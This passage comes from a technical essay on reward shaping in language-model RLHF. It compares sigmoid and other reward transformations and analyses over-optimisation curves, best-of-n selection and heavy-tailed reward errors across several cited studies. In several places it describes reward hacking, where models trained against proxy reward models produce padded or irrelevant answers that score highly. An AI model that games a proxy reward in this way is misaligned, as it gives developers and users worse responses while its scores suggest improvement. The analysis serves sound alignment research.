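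Two larger models evaluated the results. One was a T5 network trained on the same preference data, and the other was a PaLM 2 model that picked the better of two responses. In both evaluations, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence. It also led to fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. Models trained on raw rewards had learned to write lists when the goal was helpfulness, and to tell people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer when the goal was harmlessness. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid.

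Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the training formula. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference reward gave worse results than the raw reward. The benefit therefore depended on where the curve flattened, which was around 0 on every prompt when the reference reward was not subtracted.

The T5 judge counted a helpful response as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which was also the log-sigmoid's reference. A response far above that standard counted no more than one just above it. This kind of measure can favour flattened rewards even if the raw rewards are correct. The earlier example of answers scored 0, 2 and 4, with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, can illustrate this, with the middle answer as the log-sigmoid's reference.

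| Training reward, at a KL divergence of 1.06 | Probabilities after training | Average reward | At least as good as the middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7%, 27%, 66% | 3.17 | 93% |
| Log-sigmoid | 2%, 40%, 58% | 3.11 | 98% |

With a stricter standard that only the best answer meets, the raw reward would win by 66% to 58%. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 judge used no threshold, so the choice of threshold probably explains only part of the improvement. But both judges recorded only how often responses won, not how much better they were.

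The same researchers also combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards in best-of-n sampling, with $n$ up to 191. Adding the transformed rewards worked better than adding the raw ones. An increasing transformation of a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, so this improvement must come from how the transformation changes the trade-off between the two properties.

### Sigmoid rewards and their rivals

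Fu and colleagues call their centred sigmoid "Preference as Reward". Their main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and roughly 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second network, called the critic or value network, to predict the reward from an unfinished response. PPO makes a choice more likely if it leads to a higher reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to a lower one.

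The table gives results after one pass through the data. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are sets of test prompts, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The AlpacaEval win rates compare each trained model with the model before PPO and are adjusted for answer length, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training reward | Shape at any one moment | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
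| No PPO | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | Straight line | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised with the running mean and standard deviation | Straight line | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | Flat at both ends | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | Flattens at the top | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | Straight line | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | Flattens at both ends | 70.8% | 5.06 |

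The win rate of the model trained on the log-sigmoid declined during training while its reward model scores kept rising, as also happened with the raw reward. The model ended slightly below its starting point on AlpacaEval but still did far better than the one trained on the raw reward. Wang and colleagues had also found the log-sigmoid better than the raw reward, but they did not test the sigmoid or min-max rescaling. Fu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.005 for every method, so the models in the table moved different distances from the reference policy.

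Other ways of restraining training also helped. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but increased the win rate against the starting model. Capping the reward at a fixed value had a similar effect. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint from a training run. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

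Further experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness data and four base models. Under PPO, training on the raw reward failed for three of them, and the win rate of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to zero. The sigmoid prevented these failures. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons for one of the sigmoid-trained models. They found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

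The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1-8B, the raw-reward model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while the sigmoid-trained model finished near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw-reward model finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

### Three explanations

Flattened rewards might help because a response with a very high reward is only slightly better than one with a high reward. Another explanation is that the reward model is unreliable at high scores, so optimizing for them produces bad responses. Large rewards may also be hard for the critic to predict, in which case bounding them would make training more stable.

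The failures with raw rewards count against the first explanation. If value only flattened as reward rose, training for more reward would bring smaller and smaller gains, but the model trained on raw rewards lost almost every comparison with the model it started from. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and defence, one such model wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". People don't value this even slightly more than a good answer, so a higher score no longer meant a better response.

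Fu and colleagues found direct evidence that high scores were unreliable. They compared the reward model's predicted chance that a response would beat the reference with how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred that response. The two agreed fairly well up to a prediction of about 80%, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.4 over the reference, and less well above that. This is a reason to distrust large leads, regardless of how valuable an excellent response is.

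The critic's training error was also much steadier with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues give a theorem that limits the variance of the total reward, but with their discount factor of 0.999 that limit is a million. A more informative limit comes from the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1, which means the variance of its output can't exceed 1/4.

Bounding the reward is not enough. An uncentred sigmoid has the same bounds as a centred one but did much worse. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the scores. Standardising the reward failed as completely as using the raw reward, even though it keeps the spread steady, which should help the critic.

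The success of min-max rescaling is especially hard to explain by diminishing returns, because at any moment the rescaling is a positive affine transformation. Standardising is one too, yet its win rate was 0.03%, compared with 67.0% for min-max rescaling. One likely reason is that the two methods change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If 33,000 rewards follow a normal distribution, they span about eight standard deviations, so min-max rescaling turns a gap of one standard deviation into about 1/8, while standardising turns it into 1. With the same penalty weight, the penalty is therefore about eight times as strong relative to the reward under min-max rescaling. The centred sigmoid also strengthens the penalty, since its slope is never more than 1/4.

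Comparing the sigmoid with the log-sigmoid gives another reason for doubt. The two curves flatten almost identically for very good responses and differ mainly below the reference. Fu and colleagues also used ordinary responses as the reference for the sigmoid but the 85th percentile for the log-sigmoid. These two differences probably explain the gap between the curves' results, rather than how each curve treats improvements at the top.

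GRPO removes both the critic and the common scale of the rewards, so the remaining effect comes mostly from curvature, and it was small and inconsistent. Something other than a steadier critic must have caused the improvement with Llama. Unreliable scores are the obvious candidate, because the raw reward kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Testing the critic separately

The critic can make training unstable even when the reward is exactly right. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A standard critic predicted values outside this range, and training became unstable. Limiting the critic's predictions to between 0 and 1 made training stable without any change to the reward. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems,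 removing this limit slowed learning and lowered scores on a separate mathematics competition. The reward was correct and had only two values, so neither diminishing returns nor an unreliable reward model could have caused these problems.

In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) flattened part of a known reward for robot control. They used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a position and stay there, and either capped the reward's penalty for speed or left it unlimited. They measured success directly, as the longest time the robot stayed close to the target while moving slowly enough.

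| Robot | Speed penalty | Time at the target | Critic's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum | None | 6.87 s | 320 |
| Two-link pendulum | Unlimited | 0.02 s | 26,500,000 |
| Two-link pendulum | Capped | 5.72 s | 1,040 |
| Seven-joint arm | None | 14.58 s | 0.5 |
| Seven-joint arm | Unlimited | 0.01 s | 1,090 |
| Seven-joint arm | Capped | 9.46 s | 149 |

The cap restored most of the performance and greatly reduced the critic's error. It also made speed matter less to the total reward, so the critic's lower error may not explain the whole improvement. The cap flattens the bottom of the reward scale, where the robot is moving much too fast, and leaves the top unchanged. If better performance were evidence about the shape of value, this experiment would support the opposite of diminishing returns.

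### Testing the reward model separately

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GRPO, which has no critic, and stretched high rewards instead of flattening them. They raised the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2 become 1, about 26 and 256. In a group of those three responses, the standardised advantages would change from −1.22, 0 and 1.22 to −0.81, −0.60 and 1.41, so training would discourage the middle response almost as much as the worst.

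With these stretched rewards and a KL penalty, scores from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Stretching did not change the order of the responses, and there was no critic, so the shape of the reward can do harm by giving a few extreme scores too much influence. Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises very large increases in a response's probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse even though the rewards were just as stretched. A developer can therefore limit the damage without reshaping the rewards to have diminishing returns.

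Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, reduce the influence of uncertain scores instead of high ones. In their example, the reward model scores two answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. It gives a concise answer 8 points and a bloated one, full of bold text and buzzwords, 20. The good answer falls below the group's average of 9, so GRPO discourages it. Their reward model also estimates a range for each score, and the training program gives less weight to responses with wide ranges. On three datasets, they report less reward hacking (raising the score without improving the response) than with standard GRPO. A high score with a narrow range keeps its influence. That makes sense if the problem is unreliable scores, but not if high rewards are worth little.

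Errors at the top of the scale are particularly costly because training shifts probability towards it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse this for quantile rewards. If $g(u)$ is the true quantile of a response that the reward model places at quantile $u$, the trained model's win rate against the reference policy is

$$\frac{1}{\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du.$$

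The exponential gives the most weight to values of $u$ near 1, especially when $\beta$ is small. The table applies the formula to a reward model that ranks every response correctly and to two that each reverse the order of half the responses. In each row, all three models have the same KL divergence.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Everything correct | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
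| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

When the top half is reversed, weakening the penalty first raises the win rate and then lowers it, even though there is no critic and value does not flatten.

Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, who also worked on the log-sigmoid, tried with their colleagues in this paper to make the reward model better at telling excellent responses apart. They scored medical answers against written criteria and asked GPT-4.1 to refine the criteria by comparing pairs of responses. Training on the original criteria gave a win rate of 21.7% against a strong opponent. Refining them with one pair of good responses raised this to 22.4%, one pair of great responses to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of great responses to 34.4%.

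GPT-4.1 also judged these contests and may have favoured its own criteria. But scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. Learning to recognise differences between great responses should have achieved little if those differences hardly mattered. These results suggest that developers should try to make high rewards accurate, and flatten them only when they can't.

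### When changing the scale does little or harms

Some changes of reward scale have almost no effect when the algorithm has no critic. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) moved every reward 30% of the way towards its group's average. Across three critic-free algorithms and two language models, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. In GRPO, standardisation cancels this change exactly, so any difference there is training noise. Min-max rescaling had a much larger effect under PPO, but it was also an eightfold reduction rather than a 30% one.

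Flattening can also stop a model from learning. *SHIFT* (2026) describes training a video generator with rewards from a video classifier. When the researchers put the classifier's scores through a sigmoid, most rewards ended up close to 0 or 1, so the differences within each group nearly vanished and training stalled. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would have enlarged those differences again, but their method only subtracts the group's average. The researchers used the raw scores instead and clipped the advantages.

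*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that standardising rewards within each group, together with a KL penalty and a change to the loss, extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Because the three changes were made together, we can't tell from the result how much the rewards' scale contributed. Standardising is also an affine transformation within each group, so its use here doesn't support claims of diminishing returns.

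### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start with a reward that is correct by definition. Suppose a language model plans deliveries for a company, and the reward is the money each plan saves. Every pound is worth the same to the company, so the value of an extra pound doesn't fall as savings grow. Researchers could train the model on raw savings and on a version of the reward that flattens as savings grow, each with and without a critic, and compare average savings at equal KL divergence. They could then repeat the comparison with a reward model trained on people's noisy choices between plans.

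If training worked perfectly, flattening a correct reward could never increase average savings, because the policy that is optimal for the raw reward already has the highest average savings of any policy with the same KL divergence. Any gain would have to come from making training easier. The table shows the results expected under each explanation alone.

| Explanation | Correct reward, with critic | Correct reward, no critic | Learned reward, no critic |
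|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening steadies the critic | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| High scores are unreliable | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Value flattens | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The researchers would also need to check whether the learned reward's highest scores were unreliable. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit for best-of-n that compares top scores with labelled outcomes. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the audit's result unchanged, so it could detect unreliable scores without assuming anything about the size of reward gaps.

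Even if the last two columns of the table showed gains, value could still flatten on other tasks. To test this, researchers would need a task where extra quality might matter less, such as explaining a medical condition, and a measure of benefit independent of the reward model and win rates. They could measure how much patients understand afterwards, or which gambles between explanations patients would accept. If each further point of an accurate reward brought a smaller benefit on that measure, value would flatten relative to reward, whether or not flattening the reward made training easier.

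## Over-optimisation curves and the unit of reward

"Diminishing returns" can also describe how a language model's answers change as developers optimise it harder against a reward model. Their quality typically rises quickly at first and then more slowly. It may eventually fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. To plot this, they need two scores. The proxy reward is the learned score that training or selection pushes up, and the gold reward stands in for true quality. The shape of the curve depends on the units of both axes.

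### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these curves at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded the gold reward during optimisation.

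Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its initial value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell.

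Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Even for one method, the shape of the curve depends on whether the horizontal axis is KL or its square root, $d$. If $\beta$ were zero, the best-of-n curve would be a straight line in $d$, but it would flatten when plotted against KL, because doubling the gain would take four times the KL.

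The researchers shifted the gold scores on the vertical axis so that the starting model averaged zero, and divided them by their standard deviation. This fixed the scale's zero point and unit but not its curvature. The labels recorded only which response had the higher gold score, so any increasing transformation of the gold scores would have produced the same labels, the same proxies and the same optimised models. Only the heights of the curves would have changed, so the two formulas describe the results on one of many gold scales consistent with those labels.

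### How the amount of data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget $K$ and the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$.

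Their theory treats the gold reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the average response.

The limit from the KL budget comes from a standard inequality, which gives for every positive $t$

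$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from the data depends on the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

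Both steps use the normal distribution, which gives the term $t\sigma^2/2$ in the inequality and the slow growth of the maximum in the counting argument. But the procedure that comes close to the bound uses only the order of the responses. It compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, ranks the responses and picks the highest-ranked relevant one the budget allows.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they chose the $n$ that gave best-of-n its highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The formula $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless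 labels, and 95% to 96% with noisy Bradley-Terry labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences. The law also held when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential formula for KL-penalised training.

These fits are good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, since a formula proportional to $M$ accounted for only 57% of the variation for the smallest proxy. They are weaker evidence for the square root. For the same proxy, a formula using $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% of the variation and one using $\sqrt{\log M}$ for 99.2%, and the $\log M$ formula did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ differs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its range. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

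On the four prompts the researchers examined, the real gold scores were not normally distributed either. They were skewed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The law may therefore hold for somewhat different distributions, but it can't hold for every rescaling of the gold reward.

### The same ranking on four scales

Best-of-n shows how much the gold scale matters, because we can calculate its curves exactly. Suppose the proxy ranks responses perfectly and no two responses tie. Let $u$ be a response's quantile among the reference policy's responses, which for single draws is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

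$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ draws.

The average gold reward depends on the score we attach to each quantile. If the score is the quantile $u$ itself, the average is the chance that the best of $n$ draws beats one fresh draw. Each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best, so this chance is $n/(n+1)$.

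If the score is $-\log(1-u)$, the score of a single draw follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. We can treat the scores of $n$ draws as the lifetimes of $n$ light bulbs. The first failure takes $1/n$ on average, the next a further $1/(n-1)$, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a further 1. The longest lifetime, which is the highest score, therefore averages $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$.

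If the score is $(1-u)^{-1/2}$, single draws follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$. The average for the best of $n$ is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}(1-u)^{-1/2}\,du=\sqrt{\pi}\,\frac{\Gamma(n+1)}{\Gamma(n+\frac12)}\approx\sqrt{\pi n},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the function that extends factorials to fractions.

| | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ | $n=256$ |
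|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 |
| Average reward, quantile scale | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average reward, normal scale | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Average reward, exponential scale | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Average reward, Pareto scale | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 28.4 |

Every row below the first describes the same responses in the same order, and best-of-n selects the same response in each. Yet over the last three steps, the gain per unit of KL falls from 0.12 to 0.01 on the quantile scale, stays close to 1 on the exponential scale and rises from 2.9 to 10.3 on the Pareto scale. Returns therefore diminish, stay constant or increase depending on the scale. (On all of them the first extra sample or two are a bargain, because a small change to a policy costs very little KL.)

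For large $n$, the KL divergence $K$ is about $\log n-1$, so we can write the curves in terms of $K$. The shortfall from a perfect score on the quantile scale shrinks like $e^{-K}$. The exponential average grows like $K$ and the Pareto average like $e^{K/2}$. The normal average grows like $\sqrt{2K}$, which is the square-root law.

If gold rewards were exponentially rather than normally distributed, the gain in the theory of Aouad and colleagues would grow roughly in proportion to the smaller of $K$ and $\log(pM)$, without the square root. Even a familiar scale can give increasing returns. If rewards are normal and each reward $r$ is replaced with its Bradley-Terry strength $e^r$, the average strength grows roughly as $e^{\sigma\sqrt{2K}}$, which eventually accelerates as $K$ increases.

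The advice that Aouad and colleagues draw from their theory is more robust than the square root, because it rests on comparing two counts and doesn't depend on how much anyone values the best response. They recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A policy with budget $K$ can search through roughly $e^K$ responses, but the data rank only about $pM$ of the relevant ones, so a larger budget doesn't give the policy any more responses it can reliably select.

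### Which peaks survive a change of scale

Rescaling the proxy leaves a best-of-n curve unchanged, but rescaling the gold reward can create or remove a peak. Suppose there are three kinds of response, worst, middle and best, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3 on one scale and 0, 1 and 1.5 on a compressed scale. When the reference policy's responses are ranked by proxy score, the bottom 50% are all the worst kind and the next 40% are all the middle kind. The top 10% are half worst and half best, because the proxy overrates one sort of bad answer.

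| Measure | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward, original scale | 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Average gold reward, compressed scale | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 50% | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| Win rate against the middle response | 25% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

As $n$ grows, best-of-n draws more often from the top 10%. On the original scale, responses there have an average gold reward of 1.5, which is higher than the middle response's reward, so extra samples always help and a researcher would report no over-optimisation. On the compressed scale, their average is 0.75, so the curve peaks at $n=6$ and then falls.

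Win rates don't change with the gold scale, but they do depend on the baseline. In the example, the win rate peaks against the reference policy and levels off against a baseline that always gives the middle response. Researchers should therefore choose in advance a baseline that matters to users, such as the assistant they have now.

As with average happiness, a fall in the average holds on every gold scale only if the share of responses at or above each level of quality falls or stays the same. In the example, going from $n=4$ to $n=64$ lowers the share of responses that are at least middling from 77% to 50%, but raises the share of the best kind from 17% to 50%. The two scales give different results because they weight these changes differently. If the top 10% contained only the worst kind, the share that are at least middling would fall from 59% to 0.1% and the share of the best kind would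 stay at zero, so the average would fall on every scale. Plotting these shares would show which case applies without requiring a choice of scale.

Real win rates do peak. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as KL increased, although the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all under IPO. When the KL penalty was weak, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

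Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Both formulas become negative at high enough KL, which a win rate can't do, so they can only describe the range the experiments covered. The win rates are good evidence that over-optimisation happens, but not that it follows one particular formula.

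### Right-or-wrong outcomes

When the gold standard has only two values, the shape of an over-optimisation curve doesn't depend on which numbers represent them. Any increasing relabelling replaces 0 for wrong and 1 for right with two numbers $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is larger. If a share $q$ of the answers are right, the average becomes $a+(b-a)q$, which is a straight line in $q$. Peaks therefore stay where they were, and a gain in accuracy that was twice another is still twice as large. Programs that check mathematical answers or run tests on code give right-or-wrong outcomes, so accuracy is a natural gold scale for those tasks.

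Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever the samples include one. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability $1-0.9^n$, which is 34% for four samples, 81% for sixteen and 99.9% for sixty-four. The usual KL formula gives too high a value here because it holds only when scores never tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound, and give an example with two equally likely outputs in which the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$. In the 10% example, the limit is $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

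| Samples | Accuracy | Usual KL formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 3.17 | 2.29 |

Calculated from the exact figures, accuracy rises by 112, 39 and 21 percentage points per unit of KL over successive steps. Returns to KL diminish in this example, and relabelling right and wrong could not change that.

Accuracy scores all right answers as equally valuable and all wrong ones as equally bad. A program that fails one obscure test counts the same as one that deletes the user's files. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two needs at least three levels of quality and has to decide how far apart those levels are.

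### When very high scores stop being informative

Imperfect proxies don't always lead to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, each extra point of proxy reward then comes with a fixed amount of extra gold reward:

$$\frac{\text{variance of gold reward}}{\text{variance of gold reward}+\text{variance of noise}}.$$

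If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward never falls. It did fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so they mainly attribute the drop to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In such responses, features such as length no longer indicate quality.

*Whether or Where?* gives a more general way to see when best-of-n goes wrong. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at quantile $u$ of the proxy's scores. The average quality of the response that best-of-n selects is

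$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The weight $nu^{n-1}$ shifts towards the highest percentiles as $n$ grows. With 64 samples, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The paper proves that $V$ can't change direction more often than $Q$ does, so increasing $n$ can make best-of-n worse only if quality falls somewhere as the proxy's score rises.

Whether true quality falls at the highest proxy scores depends on the proxy's largest errors. Suppose half of all responses are right (true quality 1), half are wrong (true quality 0), and the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error. A response that scores 6 is either right with an error of 5 or wrong with an error of 6. The chance that it is right depends on how much rarer an error of 6 is than an error of 5. The table compares three error distributions: the normal, the Laplace with scale 1 (whose tails fall off exponentially),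 and Student's t with three degrees of freedom (whose tails fall off much more slowly).

| Error distribution | Chance of being right at a score of 3 | At a score of 6 | At a score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t | 75% | 66% | 53% |

With normal errors, a slightly larger error is so much rarer that an extreme score almost guarantees a right answer. With Laplace errors, an error one point larger is always 2.7 times rarer, so accuracy reaches a plateau. With Student's t errors, errors of 29 and 30 are almost equally common, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a right answer. Best-of-n accuracy then peaks, at 11 samples in this example, and falls back to 50%. *Whether or Where?* proves that the same three patterns hold for any bounded measure of quality with independent errors.

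Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they depend on quality. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being right, but a response that scores 6 has less than a 0.1% chance, because wrong answers vary more and are therefore far more likely to score that high.

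In practice such failures seem to be uncommon. The paper tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were right at least as often as responses overall. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, picking the highest-scoring program was worse than picking one at random, and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 samples.

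These results concern right-or-wrong outcomes, so they don't depend on a gold scale, but they do depend on how much optimisation was tested. Suppose a reward model's scores were misleading only among the 0.1% of responses it scored highest. Best-of-32 would select one of those responses about 3% of the time, and the damage would hardly show, whereas best-of-10,000 would almost always select one.

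### Whether "heavy-tailed" depends on the scale

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards in KL-penalised training. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t > 0$. They prove that if the reference policy's responses have heavy-tailed proxy rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

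A policy can greatly raise its average reward by giving extremely high-scoring responses more often, even if they remain rare. On the Pareto scale with exponent 2, the reference policy averages 2. One in 100 million of its responses scores above 10,000, and those that do average 20,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand, but is otherwise unchanged, has an average reward of about 22. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, whereas best-of-256 reaches an average reward of 28.4 with a KL divergence of 4.55. Yet 99.9% of the policy's responses are no better than before, so its win rate against the reference policy can rise from 50% to at most 50.05%. If the extreme scores come from errors, the elevenfold increase in average reward doesn't benefit users.

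Whether a reward is heavy-tailed depends on its scale. The logarithm of a Pareto reward follows an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, and the reward's quantile can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a developer can sometimes remove the problem by transforming the reward, but they warn against this when large values are real. A stock-trading system's reward should reflect profit, which is heavy-tailed, and capping that reward would remove any incentive to avoid enormous losses or seek enormous gains.

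KL-penalised training uses the proxy's numerical scores, so whether they are heavy-tailed can affect the training run. In best-of-n, a strictly increasing transformation of the proxy can change the tails of the scores without changing which response is selected, so the tails alone can't determine whether selection goes wrong.

Best-of-n depends on whether a very high score is still evidence of quality, and we can state that without a scale. For right-or-wrong outcomes, *Whether or Where?* shows that the odds of being right at a given score are the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of how common that score is among right answers to how common it is among wrong ones. Stretching the scores changes both frequencies by the same factor, which cancels. If the ratio grows without limit as the score rises, the top scores are trustworthy. If it approaches 1, they are uninformative, and if it approaches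 0, they are a sign of a wrong answer.

Some conclusions about error tails also hold on every gold scale. The paper proves that if errors are independent of quality and have a log-concave distribution (one whose density has a logarithm that never curves upward, as with the normal and the Laplace), the average of any increasing function of quality never falls as the score rises. The average gold reward under best-of-n therefore never falls as n grows, whatever the gold scale. Rescaling changes neither which response is selected nor this conclusion, so the errors need to have this form on only one pair of proxy and gold scales. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, the distribution of quality among selected responses eventually returns to what it was at the start, so if quality is bounded, its average rises and then returns to its starting value on every gold scale.

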